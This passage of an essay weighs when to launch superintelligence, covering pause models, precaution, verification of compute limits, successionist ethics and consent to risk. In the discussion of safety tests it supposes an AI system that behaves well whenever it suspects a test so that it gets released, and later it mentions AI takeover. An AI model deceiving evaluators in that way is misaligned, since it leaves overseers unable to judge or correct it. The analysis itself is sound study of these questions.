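With 3% discounting alone, slow progress gives the longest wait of the three, and the oddity disappears. It returns if life after a launch is twice as good. The results for fast progress barely change, so someone who expects safety research to halve the risk every year can largely ignore these disputes about value. If research is expected to cut the risk by only 1% a year, the results range from an immediate launch to a delay of three decades.

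Another reader tested what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no other adjustments, the wait would grow from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. Even modest concern for future generations can therefore justify a much longer delay.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

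The formula assumes that developers could launch a superintelligence today and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a two-stage model. The first stage lasts until developers can deploy AGI, and the second is a deliberate pause before they put it to full use. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and then to slow as they run out of easy improvements.

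In one of his eight scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year during the first stage, which lasts five years. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the risk falls as follows.

| Point in the scenario | Risk if launched then |
|---|---|
| Today | 50% |
| AGI is ready, after 5 years | 39% |
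| About 4 months into the pause | 27% |
| 1.3 years into the pause | 20% |
| 6.3 years into the pause | 16% |

In the version of the model that includes discounting, better lives after a launch and diminishing utility from extra years of life, the best pause is 1.3 years, because five more years would remove only about four percentage points of risk.

If decision-makers can also speed up the first stage, the best strategy in the model is to skip it entirely. They would get AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a 26% risk, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would have superintelligence five years earlier, but the risk would be six percentage points higher.

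That advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Expecting one is reasonable, since engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a sketch, but the 70% figure is an assumption. The model also treats a faster first stage as harmless in itself, although it would give governments less time to prepare. And the strategy fails if nobody pauses after that stage. One reader who had been considering a similar plan compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

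Safety tests could help decide when the pause should end. In Bostrom's version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. If we ignore the safety work before the first test, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%.

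The best plan is then a rule for choosing when to launch based on the evidence, instead of a date fixed in advance. In a scenario with somewhat faster safety progress than the one above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, repeatedly passing tests allows an earlier launch on average, after 4.2 years instead of 6.3, at a slightly higher risk.

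The gains in expected utility are small, at most 3.6%, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and fairly crude tests. But his tests are better than real ones in one respect, because a system that was 95% likely to kill everyone would fail them 95% of the time. A real system that wanted to be released might behave well whenever it suspected a test, and if dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, a pass gives no information about the risk.

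### Slow adoption and learning

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, measures the survival of humanity instead of individual lifespans. Under its rule, waiting is better as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing, in percentage terms, faster than the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If AI risk falls by 10% a year and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches about 1%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's model.

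The two rules have almost the same form, and most of the gap between them comes from the harm attributed to a year's delay. That harm is the death of 2.5% of the people now alive in one model and a 0.1% chance of extinction in the other.

Binder's rule also shows how safety research could backfire. A ruler who feared a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war might apply the rule to the regime's own survival, and would then launch advanced AI once its risk fell to about 9%. If researchers published a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the ruler would stop waiting and launch, although humanity as a whole should still wait.

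Some economists also favor going slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may prove seriously harmful, and some industries that adopted it would then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and more industries should adopt the technology.

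In their numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of coming and, if it comes, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology at that point cannot stop using it, and the damage is between one and five times what they produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. The best plan starts with the industries where harm would be smallest. It reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

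In this model, faster growth slows adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit. When companies bear only part of the damage, they adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a temporary ban in the industries where harm could be greatest.

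These results apply more naturally to chatbots in schools or AI in power grids than to superintelligence. In the model, disaster arrives on the same date whether one industry uses the technology or all of them do, so people learn about it by waiting. But if nobody builds a superintelligence, people can't learn by waiting whether one would turn on them. The model also counts delay only as lost output, leaving out the deaths that faster medical progress might prevent. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption might help people learn about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few industries.

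*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from wider use with learning by waiting. Wider use reveals a technology's effects but may spread a harm that nobody can reverse, while waiting is safer but delays the gains. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology can expand in a given time. For example, a regulator might let the computing power behind the largest model no more than double each year, and change the cap as evidence came in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how learning works. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon. However, a speed limit helps against extinction only if warning signs appear at a scale where people can still stop.

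### Precaution and the burden of proof

All of these models depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The precautionary principle is a rule for acting without those numbers. In the best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Applied to AI, the principle means that lacking a reliable probability of catastrophe doesn't justify doing nothing, but it doesn't specify how much precaution is enough.

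A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Häggström argues that AI developers should show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. Drug companies already have to show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

Suppose the evidence is compatible with any catastrophe probability from 1% to 50%, and the limit is 2%. Neither critics nor developers can prove which side of the limit the risk is on, so the launch goes ahead if critics must prove that the risk is above 2% and stops if developers must prove that it is below 2%. The outcome will depend on the burden of proof more often when the uncertainty is wider.

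There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They know the most about their systems, control which experiments anyone can run on them, can pay for the research and profit from a launch. The best argument against this is that no existing method could meet a strict standard of proof for superintelligence, so the requirement would amount to a moratorium of unknown length. Häggström would probably accept a moratorium for now, given his distrust of current tests. But anyone who wants superintelligence to be built eventually still needs to say what evidence of safety would be enough.

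The usual objection to precaution is that people also die from inaction. A rule against anything that might lead to mass death would forbid delaying advanced AI as well as launching it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower principle that avoids this problem. Under this principle, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when they lack reliable probabilities, have fairly little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could face intolerable outcomes under the alternatives.

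Superintelligence seems to meet the first and last conditions, but the middle one, that people have little to gain, is disputed. Bostrom denies it because almost everyone alive is certain to die within a century under the supposedly safe option. Someone who is content with an ordinary lifespan, or who expects safer medicine to extend it, could reasonably say the condition holds.

A related argument for waiting is that extinction is permanent, whereas people who delay a system can still launch it later if it turns out to be safe. But those who die during the delay permanently lose their chance to benefit from the system. The argument is therefore much stronger for someone who cares about humanity's survival than for someone who counts only the interests of people now alive.

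The investor Marc Andreessen makes the accusation against delay in its harshest form. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths which a prevented AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". The argument has four premises:

1. More advanced AI will save people who would otherwise die.
2. Slowing AI development delays those rescues.
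3. Someone who blocks a rescue is as responsible for the death as a killer.
4. Faster development does not put more lives at risk than it saves.

The first premise is plausible. The second depends on which AI people slow down, since they could halt the largest general systems without halting specialised medical AI. The third is doubtful when the rescue endangers bystanders. But the argument depends most on the fourth, which Andreessen can take for granted because he puts the chance of catastrophe at zero.

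If a six-month pause delays a system that would prevent one in ten deaths, about three million more people die. But if the pause also lowers the chance of extinction by 0.04 percentage points (1 in 2,500), it saves slightly more lives than that on average. The accusation is therefore serious when a delay does nothing for safety, such as months of pointless paperwork. It fails against a pause that even slightly reduces a risk of several per cent, unless one agrees with Andreessen about the odds.

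### How a pause could backfire

A pause could make things worse even if its planned length were right. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen, and one reader dismissed the list as "mostly just strawmen". Some items are weak. For example, Bostrom worries that a pause might come too early, and that people would then decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again. The same reader answered that this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was unlikely in 2026. That reply is fair, given how much more capable the systems are now, but it doesn't address a pause that ends before researchers have any results to show.

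Several other objections concern who would keep developing AI during a pause. Development might move to less careful companies, to uncooperative countries or into secret programmes. If a government exempted its armed forces, AI research might shift from civilian to military uses, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. A small group might also find it easier to seize power. Supporters of a pause can answer that these are reasons to make it international and to allow no military exemption.

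A pause might also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Suppose better chips and algorithms triple the effective computing power that the same budget buys each year. If developers stop training large models for three years while chips and algorithms keep improving, the first model after the pause could use 27 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. People would have had no experience of the systems in between. To prevent this, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would also restrict computing infrastructure and ban research into better algorithms. But a ban that covers more activities needs more surveillance, which adds to another of Bostrom's worries. He fears that an agency built to enforce a ban could push the world towards totalitarian rule.

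A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always wants another minute. When the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so officials postpone the launch, then postpone it again at the next date. If the officials are always healthy and not yet old, each new group may also have good personal reasons to wait. An expiry date would help, although the same officials could extend it. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless one body controlled all development.

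These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom is most attracted to one in which a leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work, since this needs no new agency and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, too short for the 1.3-year pause in the scenario above. A national moratorium could last longer but is more likely to push work into the military or abroad. An international ban deals with those problems best but is the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

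Bostrom's list shows that a badly designed pause could do harm, but it gives no probabilities, so it can't show that pausing is worse than continuing. Continuing also has risks, including the one the pause is meant to prevent. The list is most useful to people designing a pause, because many of its items have specific remedies.

### Whether anyone could verify a halt

Many of the remedies work only if countries can check that others are complying. MIRI believes that an aggressive enough policy response can avert catastrophe, and in 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of computing operations in a training run, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

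Large training runs are fairly hard to hide because they take huge amounts of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on this kind of work. They include security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that encourage whistleblowers. A country that defeated one method might still get caught by another. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify such rules with confidence, but some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to break it.

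Research into algorithms is much harder to monitor, because a small team can do much of it with ordinary-looking computers. It also weakens any limit on the computing power used for training. Suppose governments set the limit at a hundredth of what a superintelligence would need today, and better algorithms halve the requirement every year. In less than seven years, developers could train a superintelligence without exceeding the limit. Governments would have to suppress the research or keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more computers under inspection. A halt of a year or two at the largest data centres therefore looks much easier to verify than one lasting decades.

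## Whether future people and AI systems count in the balance

How long a halt is worth having also depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people count too. Someone who holds this view thinks extinction would be a terrible loss even if everyone died painlessly after a full life, because later generations would never be born.

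The phrase "or who will exist whatever we choose" covers fewer people than it seems to. Launching superintelligence in 2030 instead of 2050 would change whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations hardly anyone would be born in both cases. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives little weight to anyone born long after the decision. Bostrom simplifies further in his 2026 paper on timing by counting only people alive now.

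### Why a small risk can outweigh a long delay

Bostrom made the best-known impersonal argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, about 10²³ possible lives are lost every century that nobody settles them, or roughly 10¹⁴ a second. Bostrom also considers simulated minds. If a star's energy could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the loss rises to 10³⁸ lives a century, or about 10²⁹ a second.

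Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades gives up a tiny share of what people could do with them, while extinction gives up all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million.

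The table shows how much the case for a one-year delay depends on which view one takes. Its middle row uses the same 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers as the example of Damon Binder's model.

| Who counts | What a year's delay costs | Fall in the catastrophe probability that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now, if superintelligence would prevent all deaths | 0.75% of them | About 0.75 percentage points |
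| All future people, if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction | 0.1% of the expected future | About 0.1 points |
| All future people, with no other dangers and a billion years ahead | A billionth of the future | One ten-millionth of a point |

One critic of the person-affecting view argues that a society would probably destroy itself within a century if it slowed AI only when each year of delay cut the risk by more than about 1%. A 1% risk taken every year for 100 years leaves only a 37% chance of survival. But a successful launch of superintelligence happens once, so the argument works only if society keeps facing new risks of the same size and applies the same rule to each.

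The impersonal view also has an uncomfortable implication, because it would approve of delaying superintelligence by 10 million years to gain a single percentage point of safety. At today's rate, about 620 trillion people would die during that delay, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

The impersonal view, which counts all future people, is sometimes the more permissive one. Suppose people could never settle other stars without superintelligence, and settling them would make the future 1,000 times as valuable. Someone who holds this view should then prefer even a 99.8% risk of extinction to giving up superintelligence forever. The view gives strong reasons to wait for safer systems, but very weak reasons to refuse superintelligence permanently. Few people in this dispute want a permanent refusal. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose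 a ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

### How Bostrom's two papers fit together

Häggström observes that Bostrom's 2026 paper neither withdraws his earlier view that AI could well cause extinction nor sides with those who would like AI to replace humanity. The two papers reach different answers because they count different people. The 2003 paper already said that someone with a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of its conclusion, because people now alive benefit from new technology only if it arrives in time for them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* likewise called reducing existential risk the main moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

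Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal view in the 2026 paper as well. In a note at the top of the online version, he says he left it out to keep the text from growing even longer, and that the missing analysis "might never get done". He also suggests treating the person-affecting view as one caucus in a "moral parliament". A person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament where each theory gets seats according to how plausible it seems, and the theories' delegates bargain over what to do.

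Häggström replies that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study now and what he postpones to a future that may never come. This complaint about priorities is reasonable, because the postponed half of the analysis could reverse the advice. But in a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking literally Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

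In the online discussion, Bostrom defended his choice by noting that governments usually consider far fewer people than he did. Voters give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and relatively little to foreigners alive today. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive lives out their life happily. The critic seems right, because a government that discounts the interests of people in the year 3000 may still think it has a duty to leave a country for later generations.

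### Extinction and the same number of separate deaths

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would say the difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

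With today's population, the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people and leave 83 million. Killing the survivors too would add only 1% to the death toll. But civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the survivors' descendants could rebuild civilisation and take it much further. On Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, extinction would prevent about a million times as many lives as there are people alive today.

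Parfit's reasoning also gives a reason to reject Jones's assumption that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of humanity. If 10% of humanity died, the remaining 7.5 billion people could still have descendants.

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed about 2,500 British and American participants on this question for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They wanted extinction prevented, but most didn't think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left some survivors. More participants did when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences or described the future that extinction would prevent as a utopia. Parfit was apparently right about most people's first reaction. But the answers changed enough with the wording that the results can't settle how much weight a government should give future generations.

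### Children, grandchildren and a way of life

People can care about humanity's survival without wanting it to fill the galaxy. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine knowing that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. Scheffler expects that many people would see little point in much of what they do, such as searching for a cure for cancer or writing books. Parents would also know that their children would die early. A calculation based only on the reader's own years of life would include none of these losses.

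A commenter on a related paper objected that most people spend their time and money on themselves and their families, and hardly any on preserving the species. That is true, but it is weak evidence of indifference. Most people have taken humanity's survival for granted, so they have never had to spend time or money on it. Concern for family also includes some concern for humanity's future, since people who want good lives for their grandchildren usually want them to have a society to live in.

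We can add this concern to Bostrom's comparison of 40 remaining years of life with 1,400. Suppose each person values humanity's continuation at some multiple of the value they place on the rest of their own life, and humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. The highest acceptable risk of launching immediately, rather than never, then depends on that multiple as follows. Only the 97% figure is Bostrom's own.

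| Value of humanity's continuation, relative to the rest of one's own life | Cutoff, no discounting | Cutoff, own years discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 44% |
| Equal | 94% | 28% |
| 10 times | 76% | 7% |
| 100 times | 25% | 0.8% |

A parent who would give up the rest of their own life to save their children's world is at least in the second row, but that alone doesn't rule out a 10% risk. Someone who discounts the future and cares ten times as much about what they leave behind should refuse a 10% risk, even for a very long life. These multiples are hard to measure, and people who expect to live 1,400 years might care less about successors because they would still be here.

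### Why caring more about the future can raise the cutoff

Jones finds that a planner with a low discount rate accepts less risk when AI brings only faster growth, because extinction destroys the whole future. When AI also reduces mortality, he finds that the highest risk such a planner will accept can rise above 90%.

The explanation for growth resembles the argument in *Astronomical Waste*. If γ for income is 2, utility has a ceiling, and ordinary growth of 2% a year will take people most of the way to it within a century or two. AI gets them there a few decades sooner. When the distant future counts almost as much as the present, that gain is worth very little compared with the risk of losing everything, so the cutoff falls towards zero.

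Lower mortality is different because its benefit continues for as long as there are people. In Jones's framework, a steady yearly benefit is worth 1/(ρ + m − b) times its yearly value, where ρ is the discount rate, m the death rate and b the rate at which births add people whose lives count. Jones sets ρ + m − b at 2% in the main case. The table shows how the cutoff changes as this sum falls, with γ for income at 2. The top row matches Jones's results, and the other two follow from the same formula.

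| ρ + m − b without AI | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI also lowers the death rate from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 52% |
| 0.55% | 2.4% | 91% |

The middle row describes people alive now, with no discounting and no births. They die at a rate of 1% a year. If AI halves that rate, their remaining years double, so they can accept a risk of about one-half. The acceptable risk reaches 91% only if new people also count. With no discounting and a birth rate of 0.45%, the population shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI but only 0.05% with it, so people live 11 times as many years in total with AI. Most of that gain goes to people who would otherwise never be born.

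The result therefore depends on births staying the same when people live longer. If couples had fewer children and the population followed the same path with or without AI, m and b would fall together, the sum would not change, and the 91% cutoff would drop back to 2.4%. Birth rates have fallen in most countries as life expectancy has risen, so the very high cutoffs are hard to rely on.

### Whether AI successors could make up for the loss of humanity

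If possible lives count because they would be good, they may not need to be human. The philosopher Hilary Greaves doesn't think the end of *Homo sapiens* is a catastrophe in itself. She points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that our descendants might evolve into a different species, and that humanity will die out eventually because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe would be an early end.

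Successionists go further and think humans should accept AI as their successor. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), said in 2023 that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes both remarks and reports that Google co-founder Larry Page called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "speciesist". More recently, Elon Musk wrote that being a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence would be a good fate for humanity, according to Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one.

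Sutton and Page appeal to evolution, which describes what tends to happen and gives no reason to welcome it. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, can offer a better argument:

1. A good life has the same moral value whoever lives it.
2. AI systems could be conscious, and could live better lives than humans in much greater numbers.
3. If superintelligence replaced humanity, such systems might fill the universe.
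4. Therefore their lives could outweigh the loss of ours.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call the beings in the second premise "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. Such minds might be cheap to copy and might live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time.

Accepting this argument can remove the limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a careful path leads to a future worth 95 units, while a hasty path leads to one worth 100 unless it ends in human extinction. If nothing valuable follows extinction, haste is justified only when the risk of extinction is below 5%. The limit rises to 10% if the AI systems that replaced us would have a future worth 50 units, and to 50% if their future would be worth 90. If it would be worth 95 or more, any risk of human extinction is acceptable.

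Whether AI systems count can also change what a stated probability means. Some utilitarians define an existential catastrophe as a large loss in the value of the future. Someone with that definition could expect a 20% chance that AI replaces humanity and still put the existential risk at 2%. This is a good reason to ask anyone who gives a low P(doom) whether their figure includes scenarios in which humans go extinct and happy AI systems replace them.

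### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

The day after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Dan Hendrycks (2026), the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

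Hendrycks's evidence includes Shulman and Bostrom's work on super-beneficiaries, which does show that influential utilitarians take such minds seriously. But Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%, so no human has to die for super-beneficiaries to exist. A utilitarian loses almost nothing by agreeing to this, and in an enormously rich future even 0.01% could make every human much better off than today.

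The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humans and see this as the natural next step in evolution, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Public remarks by Sutton, Page and Musk support his claim, though none of the three is best known as a utilitarian.

Other statements that alarm critics are about handing control to AI, which is a separate issue from accepting a higher risk of extinction. Zhou reports that the writer Scott Alexander would ask an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence to arrange the universe as it saw fit. This is a hypothetical, and such a benevolent AI might well keep people alive and happy. Public quotations can't show how many people at the companies would accept a higher risk of extinction for the sake of AI wellbeing, or whether those people make the decisions.

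Effective altruists discussed Hendrycks's article in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One wrote that the movement is concerned about human extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AIs may be incapable of wellbeing or may suffer. Another replied that a successionist still has to solve alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's happiness, including its own. A third was less sure, because a system whose goal was its own wellbeing might achieve it very well after killing everyone.

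*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* casts more doubt on the reply about alignment. Alignment research is clearly good for preserving the human species and for benefiting people who exist now. But for someone who only wants to maximise total wellbeing, the essay tentatively finds its value very uncertain and perhaps close to zero, because unaligned AIs might have good lives too. A commenter objected that most wellbeing in the far future will probably come from agents who deliberately try to create it, and very little will be a by-product of economic activity. If deliberate effort produces 1,000 times as much wellbeing from the same resources, a future that devotes 1% of its resources to that effort is about 11 times as good as one that devotes none. It would then matter enormously whether the agents in charge care about wellbeing, even to someone with no attachment to humans.

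Even if a utilitarian calculation favoured replacing humans with AI, killing eight billion people against their will would wrong them. People who believe in rights can reject replacement without denying that AI lives might have value. Some defenders compare replacement to each generation dying and giving way to the next. But parents normally die after raising children who inherit their languages and memories, whereas an AI takeover that killed everyone would kill the children too.

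*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a different moral theory, in which an agent should add up the wellbeing of all beings, weighting each by how closely it is connected to the agent's own pattern of information. The value of an outcome is Σ c × w, where w is a being's wellbeing and c is its connectedness to the agent. If your child has a weight of 0.5 and an unfamiliar AI has a weight of one in a million, then 500,000 AIs, each as happy as your child, would together count as much as your child.

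Giving each digital mind a small weight raises the number needed to reach the successionist conclusion but doesn't rule it out. With 10³⁸ digital minds, they would together count for more than everyone now alive even if each had a weight of one in a trillion. The formula on its own avoids the conclusion only if the weights of distant beings are low enough to keep their total small, however many there are.

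Those low weights also apply to distant humans. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that, under the theory, a person would give themselves 360 billion times more weight than a foreign stranger. A participant in the effective altruists' discussion noted that, in an example in Hendrycks's paper, a family dog gets about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that the theory supports racism, but these weights are a serious drawback, and a rule against killing people would justify rejecting succession without them.

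Ordinary concern for family and culture seems to be a mixture of these views. Most people favour their own children without thinking that strangers hardly count, and they want humanity to continue without wanting as many people as possible. *Democratising Risk* argues that the moral assumptions behind much research on extinction don't represent these preferences, and that they influence which risks researchers study and which policies they recommend. It proposes separating the study of how extinction might happen from the question of whether it would be bad, and using democratic deliberation to decide what to protect.

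## Consent and the authority to take the risk

People who agree about what is worth protecting may still disagree about who is entitled to put it at risk. Häggström describes a taxi driver who asks his passengers before jumping an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, by contrast, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI's models may put at risk.

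The example combines a bad gamble with a question of consent. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death shortens life by 146 days on average, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. Suppose instead that everyone in the car has swallowed poison, and that jumping the bridge would get them to the antidote sooner and raise their chance of survival from 50% to 90%. If the driver had time to ask the passengers but jumped without asking, he would still have made a decision that belonged to them, though most would probably forgive him. Consent matters even when the gamble is good, but ignoring it is much worse when the gamble is bad.

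A surgeon asks for consent before an operation that endangers only the patient. The closest precedent for risking everyone's life is Trinity, the first nuclear test. Nobody outside the Manhattan Project had a say in whether to risk igniting the atmosphere. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that at the time. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler case, in which a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. Most people would say that sending the load across without reinforcing the bridge was wrong, even if the bridge held.

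The Manhattan Project at least acted for an elected government in wartime. AI companies act for themselves, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, blames governments for letting them. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, had already used the image, adding that almost every chamber was loaded. Bostrom uses his surgery comparison to answer the objection that the gamble is a bad one, but Russell also objects that the companies are gambling with other people's lives.

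### The argument from consent

The complaint can be set out in five premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone has a right that others not kill them.
2. That right also protects people from serious risks of being killed, unless they agree to take them.
3. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a serious risk of death.
4. Almost nobody has agreed to take that risk.
5. Nothing else justifies imposing it.
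6. Therefore building superintelligence wrongs nearly everyone, even if no disaster follows.

The second premise is plausible for large risks. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. The premise is harder to defend for small risks. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how slight a probability of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If every increase in risk violated someone's rights, nobody could drive a car through a town. But any numerical cutoff looks arbitrary to someone who thinks that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

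Nozick's puzzle matters less for a 10% risk of extinction, which is not much below the 17% risk from a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. People who think the true risk is negligible will reject the third premise instead.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute. Paying for a chatbot isn't agreeing to a risk of extinction, and most people have never been in a position to agree or refuse. Well over two billion of them are children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how, in medicine, an earlier written instruction or a proxy takes the place of consent from patients who can't decide for themselves. Parents could perhaps act as proxies for their children, but a parent who wants advanced AI for his own benefit has a conflict of interest.

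Most of the argument's difficulty lies in the fifth premise, because societies constantly impose risks on people who have not agreed to them.

### Why everyone cannot have a veto

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that informed consent does not carry over from medicine to large engineering projects. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, but a railway affects everyone who lives near it, so requiring consent would give each of them a veto. If one person in a thousand objects, a line through a city of a million people will meet about 1,000 vetoes. Requiring everyone's consent would prohibit nearly all large projects, including those that have made people richer and healthier. Hansson would not call a weaker requirement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

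A veto could also block a moratorium, because banning advanced AI affects everyone too, and among eight billion people somebody would certainly object. If both building and banning required unanimous consent, neither could happen, and the result would depend on which one counted as doing nothing. A government that inspects data centres and closes some of them is interfering with people, which weakens any argument that a ban needs no permission because it leaves people alone.

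Hansson's argument shows that people can't have a veto over every risk, but a veto over very large ones might still be workable. Most big projects expose bystanders to only small dangers. Even driving, one of the most dangerous activities that modern societies permit, gives an American roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a road accident. A rule could deny people a veto over risks of that size and still grant one over a 10% chance of death. Such a rule would stop few ordinary projects, but it would stop superintelligence for as long as the risk stayed that high. People who accept the argument from consent would regard that as the right result.

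### Majorities, imagined agreements and payment

Häggström asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which he thinks would amount to a blanket prohibition. In his earlier paper, he set the minimum for legitimate consent in a democracy as elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He wants this even if no catastrophe follows, because success would also transform work and the rest of society.

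If two-thirds of the world voted to go ahead with advanced AI, about 2.8 billion people would still face the risk against their will. People usually accept losing a vote because they can win the next one and reverse the decision, but nobody could reverse extinction. A vote in the United States, whose laws bind most of the leading companies, would give the decision much more legitimacy than it has now, but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk.

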